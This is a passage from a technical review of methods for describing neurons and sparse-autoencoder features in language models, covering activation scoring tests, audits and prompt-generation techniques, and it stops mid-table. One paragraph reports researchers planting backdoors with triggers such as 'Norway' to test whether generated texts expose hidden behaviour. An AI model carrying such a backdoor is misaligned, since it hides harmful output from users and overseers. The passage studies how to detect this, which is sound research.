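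*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) provides something like the comparison missing from the 3.5% result. It compares a trained model's real pairing of keys and values with shuffled pairings of the same keys and values. On a measure of how keys and values line up, the real pairing scored higher than every shuffled one, so training does match values to keys. Most values, however, push against the direction that activates their own key. Only about one neuron in twelve noticeably changes the next-token predictions directly, and five-sixths of those are in the last quarter of the layers. Most neurons without this direct effect act through neurons in later layers. This may help explain why Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement in the lower layers, where they suspected that the values use a different internal code.

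Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use a different kind of neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that these neurons have two sets of reading weights instead of a single key:

activation = Swish(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add its value to the output or subtract it. A list of the highest activations shows only the inputs for which the neuron adds. Small negative inputs to Swish can matter too. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that blocking the negative inputs to Swish in a few neurons per layer made several language models much worse at predicting text. Those neurons help separate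 words such as determiners and prepositions.

Top examples can also share a pattern for different reasons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) describes a GPT-2 neuron that promotes the word "number". One part of the attention mechanism activates it in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". "Predicts 'number'" describes the neuron fairly but leaves out the difference between the two contexts.

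The claim that every key has a recognisable pattern has held up less well. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, showed an annotator the top ten texts for each of 50 random neurons in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The annotator found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, or for 35 of 50 SAE features. The model, text collection and standard all differed from those of Geva and colleagues, who accepted a pattern found in three of 25 prefixes. Such a pattern might not have counted as clear here. Ye and colleagues also had a language model describe each neuron and predict when it would activate. The predictions scored 0.71 on average for the trained neurons and 0.68 for neurons with random, untrained weights, which suggests that much of the score had little to do with what the model had learned.

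Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) revise Geva's earlier account in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, writing that most neurons mix several concepts. They split each neuron's weights into simpler parts, described the parts and combined the descriptions. A language model then judged whether these descriptions or ones drawn from top examples better explained particular activating inputs. For inputs ranked 100 to 500 in Llama 3.1 8B, the new descriptions beat the strongest existing set in 63% to 69% of comparisons. For the top 100, they were nearly tied with descriptions that combined top examples with a list of the tokens most strongly associated with each neuron's weights.

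*Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 that make sense individually, and concludes that they route information rather than store facts. The layer's other 3,040 or so neurons appear to store the content, spread across so many of them that reading one at a time doesn't recover it.

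## Tests of whether descriptions drawn from top examples predict other inputs

A reader can nearly always find some pattern in a page of top examples, so researchers test whether the pattern predicts the unit's response to other inputs. Someone writes a description from one set of examples, and a scorer, either a person or a language model, uses it to predict how the unit responds to inputs outside that set. Testing on more top examples can only confirm that the description fits the top of the ranking. Weakly activating inputs test the description's coverage, and inputs that fit it but leave the unit at zero show that it is too broad.

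### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Given the description "kitchen measures" for the invented kitchen neuron, a scorer might predict 10 at "cups" and 0 elsewhere in "The recipe needs two cups of flour". The real activations are 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 6.2, 0.9 and 0, so the correlation is 0.99. In a second sentence, "He waited four hours for the doctor", the neuron reaches 3.1 at "hours", but the scorer predicts 0 throughout. The description misses one of the two sentences that activate the neuron, yet the correlation over all 14 words is still 0.88 because the strongest activation dominates the score.

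In detection, the scorer answers yes or no for each whole passage. Given the description "kitchen measures" and the five sentences of the kitchen corpus, it would answer yes for the flour and sugar sentences and no for the rest. Only the answer for the doctor sentence is wrong, so accuracy is 80%.

Fuzzing tests a description on individual words. The scorer sees sentences with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words activate the unit. If "cups" is marked in the flour sentence and "stirred" in the sugar sentence, the description "kitchen measures" leads to the right answers, yes for "cups" and no for "stirred". The description "recipes" would not help, because both sentences are about cooking.

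The three scores can differ sharply. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing scores about 0.5. A scorer that sees "is" marked can recognise such a verb, but so many sentences contain one that the description doesn't help to pick out the sentences that activate the feature. Another feature, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Simulation required the scorer to work out which part of the address activates the feature.

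### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI introduced simulation in its 2023 project on the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described a neuron from its top-activating texts and then, in a separate step, predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. Atkinson and Feucht explain that random text made a poor test because most neurons activate rarely. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

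Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, even on the mixture that included top texts. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

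OpenAI raised the scores by using larger models to write the descriptions, and by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise each description after seeing how the neuron responded. It also tried replacing single neurons with directions in the model's internal space, adjusting each direction until its activations matched a description more closely. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. Directions with simple descriptions therefore exist, but the procedure selects them for being easy to describe, so they may not be the ones that matter most in the model.

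### An audit of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 descriptions chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6%.

Their observational test looked for inputs that fit a description but don't activate the neuron, and for inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the description. For the first kind, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one matched the description. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

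The neurons responded to 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions (specificity), and 50% of the sentences that activated the neurons fitted the descriptions (coverage). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained real information, but they often predicted a response that didn't occur or missed one that did.

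| Description | Failed to activate the neuron | Activated it unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Thursday" | "Philadelphia" |
| Colour-related words | "magenta" | "bakery" |
| Reflexive pronouns related to people | "herself" | "doorknob" |

Some errors had a recognisable cause. The "days of the week" neuron also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Another neuron, described as detecting small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to "major", "enormous" and "profound". Most unexpected activations, though, came from coherent concepts unrelated to the description, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

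The 50% depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contained, so it does not estimate coverage on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI's score mostly reflected strong ones. The 64% is harder to explain away, because GPT-3.5 probably listed typical examples of each description, and more than a third of them did not activate the neurons.

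How could these descriptions have scored above 0.8 in simulation? The scoring used ten texts per neuron, five from the top and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "2000 and 2001". If a fraction n of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

With n at 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. The description would get a perfect score more than 99% of the time, even though the neuron ignores half of what the description covers. Within the 300, the simulation score did not predict the F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but a reader still couldn't have used the score to pick out the accurate descriptions.

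Vague wording is another source of error. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Any scorer has to decide such questions, so the score partly depends on how the scorer reads the description.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Their intervention experiment tested whether the model uses a neuron in the way its description suggests. Suppose some neurons are described as representing years. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". If the researchers run the first prompt but give those neurons the activations they had on the second, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the model isn't using those neurons to represent the year, at least for this task.

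Huang and colleagues ran such swaps for concepts including numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions. They chose neurons by the score of a GPT-4 description that named the concept, at random, or by measuring which neurons responded to the relevant tokens and not to others. Choosing by description worked no better than choosing at random on most tasks, with numbers the exception. Choosing by measured activation worked far better, and in the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best produced 80% of the effect of swapping all the neurons.

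The third method had an advantage because it selected neurons using tokens from the test itself, but its success does show that the model contained relevant neurons that the descriptions failed to find. However, a neuron can respond reliably to numbers without helping to convert miles to kilometres, and Huang and colleagues never found a task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether any one description is accurate. It does show that using the descriptions to choose neurons would have helped little in editing a concept out of GPT-2 XL.

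### Top examples or the whole range

The audit covered neurons. Paulo and colleagues studied SAE features and asked directly whether descriptions drawn from top examples predict worse than descriptions drawn from a broader selection.

Detection and fuzzing made a large test affordable. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. The cheaper scores also agreed reasonably well with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

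They collected activations over 10 million tokens and had Llama describe each of more than 500 features in Gemma 2 9B from 40 activating passages. These were either the highest-activating passages, a random sample, or equal numbers from different bands of activation. They tested each description on 100 other passages that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, with ten of the activating passages taken from each decile of activation strength. Since every decile contains the same number of activating passages, those 100 are a representative sample of what activates the feature in that corpus.

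| Source of the examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random description, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The figures are medians. The embedding score is the chance that an activating passage is closer to the description than a non-activating one, as measured by a small model that represents texts as lists of numbers.

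Descriptions drawn from examples across the whole range score slightly higher on fuzzing and detection than descriptions drawn from top examples. In detection, they improve on a random description by 0.23, compared with 0.21 for top examples. Descriptions from top examples do best on the embedding score, perhaps because short, concrete descriptions are easier to match by similarity. Scores differ much more between features than between these sampling methods. For descriptions from top examples, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.62 to 0.82.

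The average gap is small because two effects partly offset each other. Descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that did, especially those that activated it weakly. Paulo and colleagues give two features as extreme examples, one in each direction.

| Feature | Described from top examples | Detection | Described from the whole range | Detection |
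|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Something that separates or protects one thing from another | 0.74 | Separation in space or time, or the words "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.93 |
| Food | Food and events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | Words near prepositions, articles and terms for possession or quantity | 0.54 |

The buffer feature responds partly to spelling, and nobody could have learned that from the top examples because they were all about buffers. The theory of truncated samples predicts this failure.

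The food feature failed for a different reason. An accuracy of 0.89 on 200 passages means 22 errors. Even if all 22 were missed activations, the scorer matched the food description to 78 of the 100 activating passages, which came from every part of the range. So the weaker examples mostly fitted the food description too, but Llama's description left out the pattern when they made up most of its input. The pattern was obvious in the top examples. Writing both descriptions and keeping the one that predicts better on fresh passages would limit both failures, and Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million descriptions costs only $200.

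Evidence from 2024 suggests that using a stronger model to write the descriptions helps little. Median detection scores were 0.75 for descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for those by Llama 70B and by a human. EleutherAI, the research group where most of Paulo's team worked, had already reported in July 2024 that descriptions from the top examples of GPT-2 features were too narrow and predicted worse.

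### Rare features and easy negatives

A description can get a good detection score even if most of the passages it selects in ordinary text don't activate the feature, because half the passages in the test activate it, while hardly any do in ordinary text. Suppose a description identifies 90% of activating passages and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Its accuracy on a balanced test is about 95%. If the feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, the description selects 90 of those and 999 others, so only about 8% of the passages it selects activate the feature. A test with 100 non-activating passages would include, on average, only one that the description wrongly accepts.

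Most SAE features are active in under 0.1% of the text, according to Paulo and colleagues, so random non-activating passages rarely resemble the activating ones. This helps explain how the description "stop" could score well for the "don't stop" feature, since a random sample will hardly ever include another "stop". A harder test would use near misses, which EleutherAI suggested taking from passages that activate features with similar directions. EleutherAI also had a language model write ten passages to fit each description, and for a significant fraction of descriptions, the passages failed to activate the feature. Some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the passages, but a description that omits necessary context would produce the same result.

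Some features have no simple description in terms of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next. The texts that precede those words are hard to summarise, and the feature's detection score was 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have somewhat clearer effects on the output, so a low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless.

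### Ratings of neurons in image models

The best test with human raters used image models, so its numbers don't carry over directly to text. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for showing raters a neuron's top images and asking whether a description matched them. Raters can't tell from those images whether a description is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, or whether it fits only the strongest activations.

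They replaced the rating with a correlation over all the images:

ρ = average of [(a − mean of a) / (spread of a)] × [(c − mean of c) / (spread of c)]

Here a is the neuron's activation on an image, c is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and "spread" is the standard deviation. The score for "animal" falls if the neuron's activation is zero on images of cats, or if the neuron activates on images without animals.

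Someone has to judge c for every image, which is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that, with three raters per image, testing a single description of a single neuron would cost about $600. A small random sample won't do, because most concepts are rare. If 50 images in 50,000 show a lizard, a random sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of including at least one of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate how likely each image was to show the concept, and sampled most heavily where both this estimate and the activation were unusually high. They weighted each rating to correct for the uneven sampling, so an image that was 100 times as likely to enter the sample counted for one hundredth as much. This reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer images than random sampling. They lowered that figure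 to about 13 times fewer in the version published at a 2026 computer vision conference.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk also gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. At that rate, a rater who went through all 50,000 images would mark about 6,500 as lizards by mistake and about 43 correctly. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with the probability that SigLIP had assigned beforehand. In the 2025 version, this cut the number of ratings about fivefold, bringing the total reduction to 150-fold. In the later version, the figures are about threefold and 40-fold.

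The 2025 study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, with one concept allowed per neuron. The average correlations were:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method, fits concepts to the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to do this. They were surprised that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, didn't beat simpler methods. They suggest that these two produce descriptions that are too specific because they focus on the highest activations.

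That explanation is plausible, but the methods differ in many other ways. Oikarinen and Weng created the top two methods, and the winner, Linear Explanations, relies on SigLIP, which was also used in the scoring. However, Linear Explanations still came first on both classifiers when the researchers replaced SigLIP's prior probabilities with the same probability for every image.

Even the best average correlation, 0.195, is low. It means that the concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation, though rating errors probably lower the figure. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that methods based on top inputs might do better on SAE features. The narrow gap that Paulo and colleagues found in text is consistent with this.

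### When one kind of input fills the top

Sampling across the range helps most when a unit responds to several kinds of input and one of them produces the strongest activations. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Insights* that methods based on top examples almost always recover only the dominant kind in such cases. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to approximate a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

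A purely random draw has the opposite weakness, since weak activations are so numerous that they fill the sample. To draw 100 examples per feature, Golimblevskaia and colleagues divided each feature's activations into 20 bands by strength and gave every activation a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number in its band. An unweighted draw would take about 1,000 times as many examples from a band of 10,000 activations as from a band of 10, but the weighted draw takes only about twice as many.

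They then grouped the examples by which earlier features and which parts of the attention mechanism had contributed to the activation. A language model described each group separately and merged the descriptions. In Gemma 2 2B, features had an average of 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. A feature can have more groups than meanings, because the method can split one meaning between several mechanisms. But the averages suggest that many mid-layer features activate for more than one reason, which a reader of top examples could easily miss.

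The benefit of sampling across the range is less clear. The best descriptions in the study came from applying the same analysis of causes to top examples from a much larger corpus, with 2.3 billion tokens instead of 24 million. Descriptions from the small corpus, which used sampling across the range, were competitive and sometimes beat those from older methods that used the large corpus. The corpus and the sampling changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

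Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, apply a similar approach to ordinary neurons. Their system sorts a neuron's activations into several kinds, describes each kind, and revises the descriptions after checking them against the neuron. Predictions from the revised descriptions correlated significantly better with real activations than predictions from a description written in one pass. Some of that gain may come from allowing a longer description.

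Many features have no pattern to describe, even when the examples come from the whole activation range. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 16,384 features from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B and selected 20 examples of each, five from every quarter of the range. Three language models wrote descriptions, one of them from these same examples. Three interpretability researchers then compared the examples with the descriptions and each classified about 90 to 100 features by hand. Software extended their judgements to the rest.

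By this estimate, 45% to 51% of the features had accurate descriptions. Another 43% to 46% activated on examples with no coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the descriptions missed. The percentages are rough, because the software's labels agreed poorly with a reference set that one of Kim's team had labelled with help from a language model. All three researchers agreed that incoherent features were the main problem, and a better choice of examples can't fix those.

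Prediction scores were a poor way to find incoherent features. Kim and colleagues tried a rule that relied mainly on average fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, without human judgement. It classified 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained. The rule was lenient, since its cutoff was 0.35 and guessing scores 0.5, so a stricter one would probably let fewer through. The scores also didn't reveal a fault that showed up only when the researchers compared two features' examples side by side. The model's SAE had divided words beginning with "sta" arbitrarily. One feature responded to words such as "station" and "Stanford" but not to "state", which activated a separate feature. Each feature's description looked accurate by itself.

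## Experiments that alter inputs, activations or features

Ranking existing text is observational. It shows what accompanies a high activation, and several things may accompany it at once. In the kitchen corpus, the neuron responded most strongly to a unit of measure that followed a number in a sentence about cooking. Replacing "recipe" with "lorry" in the first sentence would test whether cooking matters, and replacing "two" with "the" would test whether the number does. Geva and colleagues ran a simple experiment of this kind by removing tokens from prefixes.

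A ranking also can't include inputs that are missing from the corpus. It measures only a unit's activation, so it doesn't show how the unit affects the model's output. Researchers have addressed these gaps by constructing new inputs and setting activations directly. They have also built artificial features with known rules to check the tests that score feature descriptions.

### Searching for a stronger prompt

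"Dreaming" is the image researchers' name for Erhan's technique of adjusting an input until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. It is harder with text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, and a search that pursues activation alone ends in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, therefore looked for the prompt t that maximises

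activation(t) − λ × cross-entropy(t)

Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token. A value of 4 means the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 55. The constant λ sets how much readability counts, and no single value suits every neuron, so the search keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, the program uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help at each position. It makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping one token, then keeps the best prompt for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape local optima.

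Thompson and colleagues constructed prompts to activate neurons in Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile. For one neuron, they compared these prompts with the 64 examples that activated it most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for a 12-token stretch of the Pile, the constructed prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the corpus text. But 500 million tokens is well under 1% of the Pile, so searching the whole dataset would probably narrow the gap.

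This neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if". The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which would be hard to discover from a corpus where those phrases almost never appear together. The misspellings probably matter more in use, since people make them.

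Constructed prompts can be as unrepresentative as top examples. Activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about examples, but many other prompts produced activations up to 5, and a search for the maximum misses these. Users are unlikely to type the prompt with the highest activation (10.2), which contained "Thedate*KKril%). example," and had a cross-entropy of 8.2.

The search is also unreliable and slow. In 60 runs from different random starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one run can easily miss what a neuron responds to. Each run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and each neuron needs its own runs, whereas one scan of a corpus covers thousands of neurons. For random directions in the model's internal space, the search's prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 scored slightly lower than the best text in 100 million tokens of the Pile.

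### Training a model to write the examples

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, replaced the search with a trained model. They took a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a language model from Alibaba, and taught it to read any direction in the original model's internal space and write text that activates it. The copy first learned from about eight million directions paired with text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to

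score(v, x) = the largest cosine between v and the original model's activity at any token of x

Here v is the direction and x is the generated text. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect match. The training needs no human labels, and anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it.

On directions taken from the model's activity on unseen web text, a single generated text had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025. If that rate continued, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't assume, the best passage would match the generated text at just under 2 billion tokens. Thompson and colleagues' search averaged 0.40 on a subset of these directions, and one run of it took 280 times as much computation as generating 64 texts.

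The results for SAE features are weaker. De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated texts for 512 features and estimated what the best of eight texts would achieve for each. The best text activated the feature 89% of the time but beat the corpus's highest activation only 31% of the time, and for the median feature it reached 88% of that peak. Among the rarest quarter of features, it activated the feature only 62% of the time. Generation failed far more often for features tied to a position in a template, list or table than for topic features, apparently because the direction alone doesn't specify the layout. Suitable text does exist for many of the rarest features, since a language model given 16 corpus passages for each feature activated 85% of that quarter.

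De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tested whether generated texts produce better descriptions than top corpus passages. For each feature, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one description from the top 16 corpus passages and another from the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts. The same model used each description to classify 20 fresh passages that activated the feature and 20 that didn't, half of them near misses.

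| Source of the 16 examples | Detection | Activating passages accepted | Other passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top corpus passages | 0.81 | 71% | 91% |
| Generated texts | 0.68 | 38% | 99% |

Descriptions drawn from the generated texts were too narrow. One feature responds to reports of scientific discoveries, and its strongest generated texts were all variations on "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds". The description based on them mentioned computational analyses and compounds, and scored 0.62. The corpus passages covered genes, diseases and drugs, and the description based on those scored 0.88. Choosing 16 of the 64 generated texts for variety raised the average score only to 0.69, perhaps because all 64 tend to show one aspect of the feature.

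The comparison favours the corpus because the test passages were also corpus text and the 16 corpus passages contained nearly twice as many words as the generated texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't run the reverse test of classifying generated texts. But ordinary text is the right test for a reader who wants to know how a feature behaves on it. Top passages also had their usual weakness, as the descriptions drawn from them matched only 37% of the most weakly activating passages.

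Generated examples are much more useful for behaviour that ordinary text doesn't display. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 32 backdoors in the model, each of which produced a few unrelated words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each backdoor had one direction that detected the trigger and another that produced the hidden words. When the trained copy was given the second direction, 85% of its texts contained a hidden word. For the 16 backdoors on which they searched 10 million short passages, only 2% of the top passages contained one. (They tried each direction with both signs and kept the better result, so these rates are upper limits.) The trained copy found the trigger less often, at 69%, compared with 49% for the corpus. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the generated texts never contained it, so this method could show what a backdoor does without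 revealing its trigger.

The generated texts read naturally. Gemma 4, a separate model, assigned them a slightly higher probability than it assigned to the real passages whose activations they were meant to reproduce. They are therefore more plausible as real inputs than the strings a search produces, but they still show only that a direction can be active. Measuring how often it is active requires counting activations on real inputs.

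### What a feature does to the output

Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts to check existing descriptions. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues altered activations to write new descriptions. They ran a model on 32 short random passages, forced one feature to a high activation and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. A language model then wrote a description from the list of those tokens. They also tried the multiplication by output weights that Liu and Deng later used, which takes less compute.

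They tested these descriptions, and others drawn from top examples, in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The description passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average, by any margin. For the output test, the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. The description passed if another language model, acting as judge, could use it to pick out the described feature's continuations from the three sets. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

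The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first. The first and third columns cover SAE features of the residual stream.

| Basis of the description | Gemma 2, between layers | Gemma 2, feed-forward SAE | Llama 3.1, between layers | Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| Output weights | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
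| Forced activation | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three kinds of evidence | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |

Descriptions from top examples predicted inputs better in every column. They usually did worse on outputs, and for Gemma's feed-forward features they were about as good as guessing. But for the Llama SAE features, they did as well on outputs as descriptions from forced activation. Giving the describing model all three kinds of evidence helped most with Gemma. In the first column, it scored 10 points higher on inputs and 8 points higher on outputs than the best single method. With the Llama neurons, it gained almost nothing on inputs and did worse on outputs than the output weights alone.

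Combining a feature's top examples with the tokens it promotes can reveal what neither list would alone. One feature's top examples concern bids and competition, while the tokens it promotes are forms of "war". Together they suggest that the feature predicts "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the top-example and output-weight descriptions of 100 Gemma features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the two descriptions covered complementary aspects, and in another 23% the output description was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

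Conversely, features with different top examples can have nearly the same effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two features of a small Pythia model, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "his" and "whose". They added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was naturally active, such as "The organization has one clear". Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next word by similar amounts, an overlap that a reader would have had no reason to suspect from the top examples. Zhang and Wang chose "aim" after an exploratory search, so the experiment doesn't show that the features have similar effects on every word.

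Some features have no top examples because nothing in the corpus activates them. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features appear dead in this way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for a sample of them, using the tokens from the output methods and sentences based on the resulting descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features between layers and 9% of those in feed-forward layers, so the corpus had missed inputs that activate some of these features. But nearly three quarters of the features they activated responded to a prompt of two tokens, the marker that opens every text and one other. Few users send anything like that, so a feature that activates only on such a prompt may never matter in deployment.

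Describing a feature by its outputs takes little compute. Using the output weights requires one multiplication, and forcing the feature's activation requires only a few short runs. But the resulting descriptions are limited to what the vocabulary has words for, which excludes features that track a token's position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't separate the tokens a feature promotes from those it suppresses. Like constructed prompts, holding a feature at a high activation at every position can put the model in a state that no real input produces, and the feature's effect there may differ from its effect in use.

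### Features with known rules

Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so it is hard to tell whether a scoring test gives the correct description a higher score than a false one. Zhang and Wang avoided this problem by building 80 artificial features. Each responds strongly to one kind of scene, moderately to another and not at all to a third. They gave every feature a correct description and a false one that reverses the strong and moderate responses. For the kitchen neuron, the false description would be "measures of time, and more weakly kitchen measures".

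Five methods scored both descriptions on the same examples. In Zhang and Wang's own method, DAME, a language model sees the description and three examples, then ranks the examples by predicted activation. The score is the share of rankings that are exactly right, and guessing would get one in six right. Another method predicts the activation on a scale of fixed steps, much as OpenAI's simulation does. The other three predict only whether the feature is active. The percentages in the table's last column count a tie as half a success and follow from the gaps Zhang and Wang report between methods.

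| Scoring method | Features where the correct description scored higher | With ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking three examples (DAME) | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| Predicting activation in steps | 67 of 80 | 88% |
| Yes-or-no detection | 22 or fewer | 58% |
| Yes-or-no scoring in the style of earlier automated tests | 22 or fewer | 31% |
| Adapted fuzzing | 22 or fewer | 24% |

Both descriptions imply the same yes-or-no answers, so a yes-or-no method should tie them every time and score 50%. Two such methods scored well below that, meaning they rated the false description higher more often than the true one.

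The experiment favors DAME, because the false descriptions are wrong about exactly what DAME tests. It didn't include descriptions that were too broad or that missed a second meaning, which are more common faults in real descriptions. Still, it reveals a kind of error that detection and fuzzing miss. Paulo and colleagues used those two scores to compare top examples with examples from the whole range, so the small advantage they found for the whole range may understate how much it helps to show a describer strong and moderate activations side by side.

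The choice of test can also change conclusions about real features. Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. Among the quarter of features that account for the largest share of activation, 61.8% of the rankings were exactly right, compared with 64.1% for the rest. In two SAEs where this gap was large, at 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features found no gap. The pattern appeared in only 42% to 50% of the SAEs they tested for three larger Qwen3 models. The top examples alone can't reveal it, because they include no moderate activations for comparison.

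## The same model examined with different text collections

The description of a unit also depends on which text collection a researcher searches. In April 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences from several collections by how strongly they activated one BERT neuron. The top sentences from each collection shared a clear pattern, but the patterns from different collections were unrelated. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion. BERT is tiny by today's standards, but the experiment can be run on any model, and researchers have since tried something similar with SAE features.

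### Neuron 221

The four collections were 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT processes a whole sentence at once, with a marker at its start. After the last layer, 768 numbers at that marker summarize the sentence, and each of those numbers is a "neuron" in this study. Every neuron has a value for every sentence, usually between −1 and 1, so no clear line separates active neurons from silent ones.

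Neuron 221 looked easy to describe in each of three collections:

| Collection | One of the top sentences | What the top sentences share |
|---|---|---|
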